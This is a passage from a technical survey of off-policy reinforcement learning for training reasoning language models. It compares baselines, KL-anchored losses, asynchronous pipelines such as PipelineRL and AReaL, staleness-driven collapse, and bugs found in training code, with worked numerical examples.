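For long responses, TOPR's penalties would probably vanish too soon. Token clipping combined with a mask or veto on whole responses is better supported there, because the token ratios stay usable while the mask filters out responses the model has become very unlikely to produce. BAPO's adjustable range is worth trying when penalties dominate the batch. No experiment described here compares TOPR, BAPO and the mask on the same model and data, so this advice is based more on how the rules work than on measured differences.

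All of these rules share a drawback: a safe penalty on a rare response barely changes the model. The step that leaves A at 28.9% reduces B only from 1% to 0.97%. For most tasks this matters little, since the model rarely gives B anyway. But in the two-response example, a developer who needs to reduce B from one in a hundred to one in a thousand would need thousands of updates. Using fresh samples would be no faster, because on-policy penalties shrink at the same rate.

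## Changing the baseline or staying close to the old policy

Some methods train on old responses without weighting by the importance ratio. They either change the baseline or add a term that keeps the model close to the policy that generated the responses.

### What the baseline does to old data

A baseline leaves the expected on-policy gradient alone but changes the off-policy one. For a baseline $b$, the naive gradient on the logit of response $k$ is

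$$\mu_k\,(R_k - b) - \pi_k\,(\bar R_\mu - b)$$

The part that depends on the baseline is $-b\,(\mu_k - \pi_k)$. A negative baseline therefore raises the logits of responses that μ gave more often than π does, and lowers the logits of those that π gives more often. In the three-response example, the average reward in the old data is −0.6 and the smallest reward is −1:

| Response | No baseline | Baseline −0.6 | Baseline −1 | On-policy |
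|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | +0.374 | +0.32 | +0.284 | +0.412 |
| B (wrong) | −0.594 | −0.24 | −0.004 | −0.006 |
| C (wrong) | +0.22 | −0.08 | −0.28 | −0.406 |

With a baseline of −0.6, the update no longer promotes C. But the gradient on B stays at −0.24, its value when π and μ were identical, however rare B becomes, because the term containing π is zero at this baseline. With a baseline of −1, wrong answers have an advantage of zero, so only correct answers contribute to the update.

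Le Roux and colleagues express this as a decomposition of the loss that naive REINFORCE minimises:

$$\text{const} + R^+\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu^+\|\pi) - R^-\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu^-\|\pi) - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\pi)$$

Here $\mu^+$ is the old policy restricted to rewarded responses and weighted by their rewards, $\mu^-$ is the same for penalised responses, and $R^+$ and $R^-$ are the total rewards and penalties. The first KL term pulls π towards the rewarded responses, and the second pushes it away from the penalised ones. A negative baseline also pulls π towards all responses sampled from μ, while a positive one pushes it away from them.

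A baseline of −0.6 cancels 60% of the penalty on B, but the other 40% still grows without bound as B's probability approaches zero. Le Roux and colleagues conclude that guaranteeing stability generally requires lowering the baseline to the smallest reward, which throws away the information in the failures.

### AsymRE

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, find a less demanding condition. Their algorithm, AsymRE, is the naive update with an adjustable baseline. They prove that if every response has its own logit and the baseline is below μ's average reward, training on fixed data converges to

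$$\pi_\infty(y) = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \mu(y)\,(R(y)-b)-\tau\big)}{\bar R_\mu - b}$$

where $\tau$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose μ gave one correct response 15% of the time, another correct response 5% of the time, and wrong responses 60% and 20% of the time. The average reward is again −0.6, and the policy settles here:

| Baseline | Common correct response | Rarer correct response | Wrong responses |
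|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| −1 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| −0.8 | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| −0.7 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.6 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Raising the baseline makes the final policy less varied. Once the baseline reaches the average reward, the policy usually ends up with a single response, and above that point the starting policy affects which one. (In Huo and colleagues' terms, baselines below, at and above the average are the positive-dominant, balanced and negative-dominant regimes.)

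The formula also yields a guarantee. Solving it for $R(y)$ and averaging over the final policy gives an expected reward of

$$b + (\bar R_\mu - b)\sum_y \frac{\pi_\infty(y)^2}{\mu(y)} + \tau\sum_y\frac{\pi_\infty(y)}{\mu(y)}$$

The first sum is always at least 1 and $\tau$ is never negative, so the final policy gets at least as much reward as μ did.

If the trainer then collects new data and repeats the process, the policy gradually concentrates on the best surviving responses. A very low baseline makes this slow. For example, if one response has reward 1 and another has reward 0.8, each later round multiplies the odds of the worse response relative to the better one by 0.6 with a baseline of 0.5, but by 0.98 with a baseline of −10. A baseline that is too high can eliminate the best response in the first round.

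Arnal and colleagues tested this on a bandit problem, in which the policy repeatedly chooses one of 100 options with fixed expected rewards. μ's average reward was about 0.54. When training used a single set of old data, higher baselines generally led to higher rewards, but no final policy averaged more than about 0.89, although the best option had an expected reward of 0.999. The final policy still chose among many options when the baseline was below 0.54, but chose only one when it was 0.54 or higher. Over 40 rounds of 500 updates, policies trained with lower baselines kept improving, while those trained with baselines at or above μ's average reward stopped improving after the first round. Baselines just below that average also led to worse final policies than baselines of 0.5 or less.

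Arnal and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen language models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics, with rewards of +1 and −1 and eight responses per problem. The generator received new weights every 250 updates. They set the baseline to each group's average reward plus an offset. Among negative offsets, those closer to zero gave higher training accuracy. With offsets of zero or above, accuracy collapsed, and it collapsed sooner for larger offsets. In a separate test on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, all seven runs with an offset of zero collapsed, while runs with an offset of −0.1 were more stable. AsymRE also learned faster than GRPO and reached higher accuracy, though they say this needs further testing.

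Even the small offset of −0.1 noticeably changes the balance between successes and failures. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives the weights for rewards of 0 and 1. With 30 correct responses out of 100, the average-reward baseline gives successes and failures a total weight of 21 each. Lowering it by 0.1 changes these to 24 and 14. When every response in a group is wrong, GRPO ignores the group, but AsymRE's lowered baseline gives each response an advantage of +0.1 and so reinforces it. This would cancel out on average on fresh data, but on old data it pulls the model back towards μ, the policy that generated the data.

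The proof does not fully remove Le Roux and colleagues' worry. With an offset of −0.1, most wrong answers still have negative advantages, and their logits can keep drifting away from the other logits forever, even after the probabilities have settled. This is harmless when each logit is an independent parameter, but a real model's logits share weights, so the drift could affect other text.

In an independent test by Lei and colleagues, AsymRE with one choice of baseline averaged 48.4% over seven benchmarks, compared with 46.4% for GRPO. AsymRE scored lower than GRPO on the three sets of AMC and AIME competition problems and higher on the other four benchmarks.

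*ASymPO* argues that in asynchronous training without μ's probabilities, the balance between successes and failures can also shift when the baseline stays at the group average. If a group has one correct response with a surprisal of 0.3 nats per token and three wrong ones at 0.6, the advantages sum to zero, but the failures together contribute twice as much to the loss as the success. Using μ's probabilities avoids this by giving all responses a common reference, and clipping keeps π from moving far from it. However, the size of the loss is only an indirect sign of trouble, because the gradient of a softmax penalty stays bounded.

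### A higher baseline that did not cause collapse

Le Roux and colleagues' experiments with TOPR, which tapers penalties as responses become unlikely, seem to contradict AsymRE. They describe the baseline by the *effective* share of positive examples. If a fraction $p$ of the responses is correct and rewards are +1 and −1, this is

$$\tilde p = \frac{p\,(1-b)}{p\,(1-b) + (1-p)\,(1+b)}$$

They built two datasets of 50,000 responses, one with 10% correct answers and one with 50%, and varied the baseline on each. With both datasets, accuracy on GSM8K peaked when the effective share of correct answers was 10–20% and fell markedly above 50%. Accuracy on MATH peaked in the same range. Setting the share by choosing which responses to include worked slightly better than setting it with the baseline.

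Setting the baseline to the average reward always gives an effective share of 50%. TOPR's best results therefore came from baselines well above the average, where AsymRE's theory predicts collapse. For example, when half the answers are correct, an effective share of 15% requires a baseline of 0.7, which gives each success an advantage of 0.3 and each failure an advantage of −1.7.

Tapering probably explains why TOPR did not collapse. The effective share describes the balance at the start of training, before the failures have lost probability. In the example, successes start with a total weight of 0.15 and failures with 0.85. Once the average failure's importance ratio has fallen to 0.1, the failures' weight is 0.085, and successes make up 64% of the total. Without tapering, the successes' share would stay at 15%.

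Tapering also limits the baseline's effect. If the trainer truncates the ratios of both rewarded and penalised responses at 1, the baseline changes the expected gradient only through responses that π now gives more often than μ did. A negative baseline pushes the probability of those responses down, and a positive one pushes it further up.

This still doesn't explain why 10–20% was better than 50%. One possible reason is that Le Roux and colleagues used the same baseline for every problem. With a baseline of 0.7, a problem that the old model solved 10% of the time has about 3.5 times the total weight of one it solved 90% of the time, so a higher baseline shifts training toward harder problems. AsymRE sets its baseline relative to each problem's average, so raising it does not shift training in the same way. Neither group tested the other's algorithm in its own set-up, so this explanation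 is untested.

### Turning the reward into a target for the log-ratio

The other approach maximises the same kind of objective as Proximal KL, with μ as the fixed policy:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)$$

A larger β holds the model closer to μ. The best policy has the same form as for Proximal KL:

$$V^* = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[e^{R(y)/\beta}\big], \qquad \pi^*(y) = \mu(y)\,e^{(R(y)-V^*)/\beta}$$

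The definition of $V^*$ makes the probabilities $\pi^*(y)$ sum to 1. Solving the second equation for $R(y)$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$J_\beta(\pi) = V^* - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

This is highest when π equals π\*, since a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the policies match. So the best policy satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\mu(y)} = R(y) - V^*$$

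for every response separately. A trainer can fit this equation by minimising the squared difference between its two sides. How often each response appears affects how closely the fit matches it, but π\* makes every error zero, so it remains the minimum whatever policy supplied the data, provided the data covers enough of the possible responses. (DPO uses the same relation, but compares two responses so that $V^*$ drops out.)

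The trainer still needs μ's probabilities, but it now uses the logarithm of the ratio. This logarithm is a sum over tokens, so a long response does not produce the enormous weights that make importance sampling noisy.

Up to a constant factor, a gradient step on the squared error is

$$\Big(R(y) - V^* - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\Big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$$

This is REINFORCE with an extra term that weakens the penalty on a response as it becomes less likely, and eventually reverses it. In the three-response example with β = 1, $V^*$ is −0.18 and the target policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 65%, 26% and 9%. B has fallen to 1%, below its target, so the bracket is −1 + 0.18 + 4.09 = +3.27 and the update makes this wrong answer more likely again. With β = 0.2, B's target is 0.014%, so the update keeps lowering B's probability until it reaches that level.

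### Kimi's variant and group-relative REINFORCE

To use this loss, the trainer has to estimate $V^*$. The developers of the Kimi models use a variant of policy mirror descent, a method that improves a policy in steps while keeping each new version near the last. As Ritter and colleagues describe it, the Kimi K2 version replaces $V^*$ with a baseline based on the group's average reward. Expanding the square, dropping constants and dividing by 2β then gives a loss of

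$$-\big(R(y)-\bar r\big)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)} + \frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\Big)^2$$

The first term is the naive update with an average-reward baseline, and the second penalises movement in either direction. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes Kimi's method in the same way and argues that the method is a sound off-policy loss in its own right. The paper similarly describes AsymRE as REINFORCE plus a term that trains the model to imitate the older policy.

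Replacing $V^*$ with the average reward changes which policy minimizes the loss, because $V^*$ is always at least as large as the average. In the three-response example with β = 1, Kimi's loss is lowest when A has a probability of about 53%. This is higher than the old policy's 20%, but lower than the 65% that is best for the stated objective.

Group-relative REINFORCE, which is GRPO's update without the importance ratio, clipping or division by the standard deviation, can be derived from the same relation. Taking the difference between two responses removes $V^*$:

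$$R(y_i) - R(y_j) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_i)}{\mu(y_i)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_j)}{\mu(y_j)}$$

Now use the current policy in place of μ as the anchor, so every log-ratio starts at zero. The first gradient step on the squared errors, summed over all pairs in a group, is proportional to

$$\sum_i \big(R(y_i)-\bar r\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i)$$

which is exactly the group-relative REINFORCE update. The derivation works for responses from any source, so a single update makes sense on off-policy data even though it is not accurate in the sense used here. But the anchor moves with the policy at every update, so many updates on the same data have nothing to hold them back. This is the balanced regime again, with logits that drift forever, and it is why such training needs clipping or a fixed anchor.

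### OAPL

Ritter and colleagues' method, OAPL, uses a fixed anchor and estimates $V^*$ from the $G$ responses in each group:

$$\hat V = \beta\log\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} e^{R(y_i)/\beta}$$

For a very small β this is close to the best reward in the group, and for a very large β it is close to the average. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The system copies the trainer's weights to the generation engine.
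2. The engine writes responses and records their probabilities, while the trainer minimises the squared error on them.
3. After $L$ updates, the system copies the new weights across and deletes the old responses, so that each estimate of $V^*$ uses data from one policy only.

The anchor is the generation engine's own distribution, so the log-ratio includes both staleness and any mismatch between the two engines.

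For mathematics, Ritter and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model using OAPL with $L = 50$ and compared it with GRPO trained on data at most one update old. OAPL scored higher on three sets of competition problems, whether the model had one, five or ten attempts. Entropy collapsed under GRPO but not under OAPL, which also trained stably with $L = 100$. The size of OAPL's advantage is uncertain because the researchers tried several values of its settings but report no such search for GRPO, and because the scores average each run's best accuracy.

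The longest lag was in programming. Ritter and colleagues generated eight responses per problem with a 14-billion-parameter model, removed the problems it never solved, and trained for one pass of about 400 updates without refreshing the generator. They then generated new responses to 4,000 problems and trained on those for four more passes. The resulting model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, an openly available model trained with GRPO from the same starting model. OAPL used about 200,000 responses, compared with about 650,000 for DeepCoder. Ritter and colleagues chose the best of four checkpoints by their scores on the test benchmark and could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score, so the evidence that OAPL needs less data is stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate.

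It is less clear that the theory explains these results, because in practice OAPL uses a β of 1 to estimate $V^*$ and 0.001 in the squared error. With rewards of 0 and 1 and half the group correct, $\hat V$ is 0.62. The loss is then zero only if the log-probability of each correct response rises by 380 nats and that of each wrong response falls by 620. If the old policy gave correct responses half the time, no policy could achieve this, because the probabilities of the correct responses would sum to far more than 1.

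The baseline of 0.62 is also above the group's average of 0.5. AsymRE's theory associates a baseline above the average with collapse when there is no anchor, so the weak anchor may be important for preventing collapse. For a response of 16,000 tokens, a fall of 620 nats is only about 0.04 nats per token, so even a small β can limit how far a long response's probability falls. There is no run without the anchor to show how much it contributes.

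### Which guarantee needs which data

Cao and colleagues compare importance weights, KL regularisation and baselines by the *coverage* they need, meaning how well the old data represents the responses of other policies. In their version of KL regularisation, the baseline is the group average of the penalised reward, which is the reward minus the log-ratio penalty. At the best policy π\*, the penalised reward is the same for every response, so its average is exactly $V^*$ and π\* is a stationary point. Kimi's baseline, the average of the raw rewards, does not have this property.

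| Method | What the theory guarantees | Coverage the theory needs |
|---|---|---|
| Full importance weights | The expected update is accurate | μ can produce every response that π can |
| KL penalty with the group average | The best policy for the KL-regularised objective, given enough data | Every policy the model could learn |
| The same with a lowered baseline | A policy nearly as good as any policy that the data covers well | Only the policy used for comparison |
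| AsymRE without a KL penalty | An expected reward at least as high as μ's | μ gives every response some probability |

The second row has the most demanding requirement. If the data contains no examples of some kind of response, the squared error cannot show that the model overrates it. Covering every policy that a language model could learn is unrealistic for open-ended text.

Lowering the baseline relaxes this requirement because it adds imitation of μ. Giving more probability to responses in the data leaves less for untested ones, so the model avoids behaviour it has no evidence about. In offline reinforcement learning, this principle is called *pessimism*. In Cao and colleagues' theorem, the necessary shift is proportional to one over the square root of the number of prompts, so the bias it adds shrinks with more data.

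The KL results also assume that the same actions always lead to the same next state. This is true when a model only writes text, but not when it calls a search engine or another tool whose results vary. When results vary, the best policy is generally not a stationary point of the KL update, but full importance weights still work if the environment behaves as it did when μ collected the data. Cao and colleagues prove their results for the exact minimum of each loss, and a training run may stop elsewhere.

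### What staying close to the old policy costs

An anchor limits how much a model can learn before it needs new data. With rewards of +1 and −1, the best policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{2/\beta}$. The table shows the most one round can achieve from two starting points.

| β | Correct answer that starts at 20% | Correct answer that starts at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27% | 0.015% |
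| 1 | 65% | 0.07% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 99.98% | 69% |

The second column of results is optimistic because with eight responses per group, only about one group in 1,250 would contain the rare answer.

Each time the data is refreshed, the improved policy becomes the new anchor. With β = 1, three rounds raise the probability of the common answer from 20% to 65%, 93% and then 99%. One round with β = 1/3 could in principle also reach 99%, but training would rely on data from a policy much further from the current one, and penalties would continue for longer before the pull towards the anchor stopped them. Lowering the baseline involves a similar trade-off, because it strengthens the pull towards μ but lets the policy improve less before the next refresh.

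OAPL's lag of 400 updates shows that a model can keep learning from old data with only a very loose constraint to stay close to the old policy. A tighter constraint would make training safer, but the model would stop improving sooner and need new responses more often.

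## Running training on delayed and replayed data

Generating new responses is often the slowest part of training a reasoning model, and hardware sits idle if the trainer waits for them. On six GPUs, Li, Ling and colleagues found that each update took 97 seconds when the trainer waited for every response, but 26 seconds when it trained on slightly older responses while new ones were still being generated.

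### Why waiting wastes machines

A GPU generates text efficiently only when it works on many responses at once. Piché and colleagues found that the throughput of a 7-billion-parameter model on one H100 rose almost in proportion to the number of simultaneous responses, up to about 128. An on-policy batch of 1,024 responses spread over 128 GPUs gives each GPU only eight. As the short responses finish, even fewer remain, and eventually every GPU waits for the longest one. Adding more GPUs hardly helps, because the longest response takes about as long as before.

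Piché and colleagues write the speed of learning as a product:

$$\frac{\Delta R}{\Delta t} = \frac{\Delta R}{\Delta S}\times\frac{\Delta S}{\Delta t}$$

Here $R$ is the average reward, $S$ the number of responses processed and $t$ the time. The usual workaround is to generate enough responses for $N$ updates at once. With $N = 32$, each of the 128 GPUs gets 256 responses, which raises the second factor. But the first factor falls once $\pi$ has moved too far from $\mu$. In their mathematics runs, the model learned about equally well per response with 8 and 16 updates per batch. It learned more slowly and less steadily with 32, and diverged with 64.

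### An asynchronous run, step by step

PipelineRL, the system that Piché and colleagues built, generates and trains at the same time on separate GPUs. Their main experiment used 48 GPUs for generation and 80 for training:

1. Each generation GPU works on 64 responses at a time. When one finishes, the engine puts it in a queue and starts on another prompt.
2. The trainer takes 1,024 finished responses from the queue and makes one update.
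3. The trainer sends its new weights to the generation engines, which pause briefly to load them.
4. The engines continue every unfinished response from its next token, using the new weights.

A long response may therefore begin under version 10 of the weights and end under version 30. If version $v_t$ wrote token $t$, the behaviour policy for the response is

$$\mu(y\mid x) = \prod_t \pi_{v_t}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

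The trainer can still compute a ratio for every token, as long as the engine recorded each probability when it drew the token.

The formula doesn't account for the *KV cache*, the intermediate results that generation engines store for earlier tokens so that they don't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. After a change of weights, PipelineRL saves time by keeping the results computed with the old weights. To test whether this matters, Piché and colleagues changed the weights repeatedly within responses, up to a maximum lag of 32 updates. The resulting text stayed much closer to the newest policy than text generated entirely with the oldest weights, and recomputing the cache brought it only slightly closer.

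If the longest response takes $t_{\text{gen}}$ to generate and an update takes $t_{\text{train}}$, the oldest token is about $\lceil t_{\text{gen}}/t_{\text{train}} \rceil$ updates old when the response is finished. With ten-minute responses and 30-second updates, the first token is about 20 updates old and the last is almost current. Faster training makes the early tokens older. In the main experiment, some tokens were more than 50,000 responses old, or about 49 updates.

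PipelineRL reached the same reward about twice as fast as a conventional system with 32 updates per batch. The conventional system's speed was partly an estimate, because Piché and colleagues simulated it inside PipelineRL and corrected for the difference in GPU use. The gain would be smaller if all responses were about the same length.

AReaL, another asynchronous system, sets an explicit limit on how far generation can run ahead. If the trainer is at version $i$ and uses $B$ responses per update, AReaL starts its $n$-th response only if

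$$\left\lfloor \frac{n-1}{B} \right\rfloor \le i + \eta$$

where $\eta$ is the permitted delay. With $B = 512$, $\eta = 4$ and the trainer at version 10, it can have started at most 7,680 responses. The trainer has already used 5,120 of these, so at most five batches are in progress or waiting. AReaL also trains on the oldest responses first. Its developers reported training more than 2.5 times as fast as a synchronous system in the best case. A tighter limit keeps the data fresher, but either side may then have to wait for the other.

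### The accuracy lost to delay

Faster updates are not worth much if each one teaches the model less. Li, Ling and colleagues compared four ways of training on mathematics, with these average scores over six benchmarks:

| Method | Text only, 8B model | With code execution, 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.07 | 45.06 |
| Asynchronous, no filtering | 36.34 | 29.24 |
| Asynchronous with M2PO | 38.82 | 39.07 |
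| Asynchronous with PACE | 41.29 | 47.91 |

PACE, their own method, drops responses before they reach the trainer. If $n$ finished responses are waiting and the target is $n^*$, it aims to reject a share of $(n - n^*)/n$, smoothed over time, and rejects nothing when the queue is at or below its target. It gives each response the score

$$K_{\text{wait}} + F\,K_{\text{gen}}$$

and drops those with the highest scores. The two $K$ terms are the waiting and generation staleness. $F$ lies between 0 and 1 and is low when newer weights still find the text about as likely as the old ones did. Suppose a long response has a generation staleness of 6, a waiting staleness of 1 and an $F$ of 0.1. Its score is 1.6. A short response with values of 1, 3 and 0.5 scores 3.5, so PACE drops the short one first. Ranking by total staleness would drop the long one instead.

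PACE took 28 seconds per update, compared with 26 for unfiltered asynchronous training. Each score is the run's best evaluation on the same benchmarks, so the scores are weak evidence that PACE beats synchronous training. But the drops in score without filtering are large enough to take seriously, especially for the model that runs code.

M2PO keeps stale responses but limits their effect on the update. Zheng, Zhao and Chen introduced it in *Prosperity before Collapse* (2025). When they trained a model on stale data without clipping, it at first did better than with clipping, then collapsed. They concluded that the old data was still useful and that ordinary clipping discarded too much of it. M2PO calculates the average squared log-ratio in a batch and drops the most extreme tokens until this average falls below a threshold. Suppose 990 tokens have a log-ratio of 0.05 and ten have −4. The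 average is 0.16, so with a threshold of 0.04, M2PO would drop eight of the ten extreme tokens and keep the other 992 tokens.

Zheng and colleagues reported that M2PO trained stably on data at least 256 updates old and matched the accuracy of on-policy training. When Li, Ling and colleagues tested M2PO on much fresher data, it recovered only a little over half of the performance lost to delay. Their runs used a different training system and could begin a response with older weights and finish it with newer ones. Their result therefore doesn't refute the original, but it suggests that M2PO's tolerance for old data depends heavily on the set-up.

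### When delay causes collapse

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, looked for the point at which training fails altogether. They trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on competition mathematics, using GRPO without any extra correction for staleness. The generator received new weights every $S$ updates. The table shows how many updates each run lasted before its reward collapsed, which was the same for both models:

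| Learning rate | S = 8 | S = 16 | S = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Stable | 160 | 160 |
| 10⁻⁷ | Stable | Stable | 320 |

Whether a run collapses depends on $S$ multiplied by the learning rate. Every stable run in the table has a product of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less, and every collapsing run has 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. Doubling the time between refreshes therefore requires roughly halving the learning rate.

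When a run collapses depends only on the learning rate. In every run that collapsed, the learning rate times the number of updates was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ at collapse. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, refreshing the generator four times as often did not delay the collapse.

The first result has a fairly simple explanation. Let $\theta_t$ be the trainer's weights, $\phi_t$ the generator's, $k$ the staleness and $\eta$ now the learning rate. The difference between the weights is the sum of the updates since the last refresh:

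$$\theta_t - \phi_t = \sum_{j=t-k}^{t-1} \eta\,u_j$$

The optimiser, AdamW, rescales each step $u_j$, so the step's size depends little on the size of the gradient. The distance is therefore at most proportional to $k\eta$. Song and colleagues prove that the error in the update is also at most proportional to $k\eta$, provided that the policy and its gradients change smoothly.

This bound limits the size of the error but not its direction, so it can't predict collapse by itself. To explain when collapse happens, Song and colleagues add a model in which the error reinforces the policy's recent movement and this movement continues across refreshes. The weights then drift at a constant speed per unit of learning rate, and leave the region where the updates are reliable once the cumulative learning rate reaches a fixed total. The model fits the data, but it assumes that the drift persists.

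The perfect agreement in the table partly reflects coarse timing. Song and colleagues date a collapse by the first refreshed generator that performs badly, so with $S = 32$ any collapse in the first 32 updates is recorded at update 32. In the runs with the finest timing, the total still falls between about 2.8 and 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Most settings had only one run, although three runs of the 3-billion-parameter model at $S = 32$ gave the same collapse times.

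Qwen3-8B, which was tested only at $S = 16$, collapsed at a total of 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, twice the Llama figure, so the constants have to be measured again for each set-up. But the table suggests that in any set-up, lowering the learning rate may only postpone a collapse. At $S = 32$, cutting it from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ let the model train for ten times as many updates, but it still collapsed. However, four runs with learning rates of 8 × 10⁻⁸ or lower survived for about 1,400 updates, well past the point where they would have collapsed under the same pattern.

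### From 4 to 16 updates per batch

Delay can also reduce accuracy without causing a collapse. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 1,600 updates with 4, 8 or 16 updates per batch. They used GRPO, GSPO and DAPO, a version of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit, each with and without their own correction, SIS. These are the average scores on four mathematics benchmarks:

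| Updates per batch | GRPO | GRPO + SIS | DAPO | DAPO + SIS | GSPO | GSPO + SIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49.05 | 52.59 | 51.24 | 55.14 | 52.44 | 53.54 |
| 8 | 49.14 | 51.64 | 51.54 | 53.41 | 50.12 | 52.22 |
| 16 | 48.58 | 51.92 | 48.81 | 52.92 | 49.03 | 50.19 |

Every algorithm scored lower with 16 updates than with 4, by between 0.5 and 3.4 points, although GRPO and DAPO scored slightly higher with 8 updates than with 4. The effect also varied by benchmark. When GRPO went from 4 to 16 updates, its score rose from 80.4 to 83.0 on MATH500 but fell from 74.1 to 69.5 on AMC23. A half-point change is too small to interpret, but the declines for DAPO and GSPO are probably real.

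SIS (selective importance sampling) uses an idea from rejection sampling. At each position, it finds the largest ratio, $M$, among the tokens that μ was most likely to choose. It then accepts the actual token, whose ratio is $\rho$, with probability $\rho/M$. The token's weight is 1 if accepted and $\rho$ if rejected.

Accepted tokens do follow π's distribution, and Li, Li and colleagues conclude that giving them a weight of 1 adds no bias. But the average weight of a token with ratio $\rho$ is

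$$\frac{\rho}{M}\cdot 1 + \Big(1-\frac{\rho}{M}\Big)\rho = \rho\Big(1+\frac{1-\rho}{M}\Big)$$

which is too high for tokens that π has come to disfavour and too low for those it now favours. In the three-response example, C has the largest ratio, so SIS always accepts it and its weight falls from 3.5 to 1. SIS is better understood as another way of accepting some bias in return for less variance. It may work well for that reason, as it improved all nine scores in the table by 1.1 to 4.1 points.

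### Why the reported limits differ so much

A loss of accuracy at 16 updates seems hard to reconcile with successful training at 256, 400 or 1,024. Learning rates explain some of the difference, but not all of it:

| Run | Updates between refreshes | Learning rate | Product | Treatment of the ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 16 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | Clipping | Collapse at 64 updates |
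| Li, Li and colleagues, GRPO | 16 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | Clipping | Completed 1,600 updates |
| Piché and colleagues | 32 | 10⁻⁶ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | Capped at 5 | Slower, less steady learning |
| Piché and colleagues | 64 | 10⁻⁶ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ | Capped at 5 | Divergence |
| Pan | 96 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | None | Accuracy below 30% |
| Pan | 96 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | Capped at 2 | Accuracy of 76–79% |

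The top two rows are the most puzzling because only one of them collapsed, although they have the same refresh interval, learning rate and training problems, and closely related models. One possible cause is the denominator of the ratio. Song and colleagues define it as the generator's probability, but they trained with verl, where one common setting recomputes that probability with the current weights, which disables clipping. If their runs used this setting, they had no working correction. This is a guess, and the two set-ups also differ in other ways.

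Pan's two rows have the same delay, so they show how much the correction matters. Other groups that report training with very large delays also rely on special handling of the ratio or the penalties. μ-GRPO drops penalised responses that have become too unlikely, M2PO drops extreme tokens, and OAPL pulls the model back towards the old policy. Ordinary GRPO lost accuracy in the tests where μ-GRPO did well.

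The word "staleness" also refers to different quantities. With 16 updates per batch, the data is 7.5 updates old on average and never more than 15. Lei and colleagues tested MinPRO at a staleness of 64 to 79, so every response was at least 64 updates old. PipelineRL's maximum staleness applies only to the first tokens of the longest responses. Updates also differ in size, since one may use 48 responses and another 1,024.

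Finally, some runs are too short to show a collapse, and some published scores would not reveal one. Most of Pan's runs lasted 100 updates, so a generator with an interval of 96 received new weights only once during training. The published scores for MinPRO and μ-GRPO come from each run's best checkpoint, so they would not show a collapse after that point.

### Checking the set-up before comparing methods

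Mistakes in the training code can affect a comparison as much as the methods being compared. Pan compared SAN, a method that gives less weight to tokens that are less probable under the model than the rest of the response, with capped importance ratios. With 64 updates between refreshes, all nine runs with SAN or a variant of it beat all six baseline runs. Pan then read the code and logs line by line and found four problems.

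Two of these errors were the recomputed denominator, which disabled clipping, and the replay queue, which kept serving the same 48 responses. The third was in the launch script, which overwrote a variable and lost the random seed for the capped-ratio runs. As a result, three runs that should have used different orderings of the training problems all used the same one. With the seeds restored, SAN's average lead fell to 0.9 points, and capped ratios were ahead on one of the three seeds. The last error was that two variants of SAN divided the loss by a different quantity from the one in their written description.

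SAN kept a lead of 7 to 10 points in a separate single-GPU set-up after Pan fixed the queue, so the corrections did not erase every difference. Pan's remedy is a list of seven checks:

1. Log each token's ratio to the probability that the generator recorded.
2. Print the full settings of every run and compare the order of its prompts.
3. Record which batch each update used, as well as its age.
4. Test the code for every loss, including its gradient, against the equation it is meant to implement.
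5. Find the range in which each baseline trains stably before comparing it with anything.
6. Compare methods seed by seed.
7. Check every claim against the code and logs.

Pan's detailed results all come from one small model and school mathematics, but none of the four mistakes depends on the model or the task. Many published differences between methods for stale data are only one or two points, no larger than the effect of a lost seed.

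### Replay buffers

A *replay buffer* stores responses so that the trainer can reuse them. It can help on difficult problems, where GRPO often learns nothing because every response in the group fails. Li, Ling and colleagues describe ARPO, which mixes fresh and stored responses to avoid groups in which every reward is the same, and RePO, which selects stored responses by their age and reward.

If all eight fresh responses to a problem earn −1, every advantage is zero. If the trainer replaces one of them with a stored success that earned +1, the success gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the seven failures gets −0.38. The update then trains the model toward the stored success and away from mistakes it has just made.

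The opposite replacement is much riskier. If the trainer adds one stored failure to seven fresh successes, the failure gets an advantage of −2.65, by far the largest penalty in the group, even though the model may no longer give that response.

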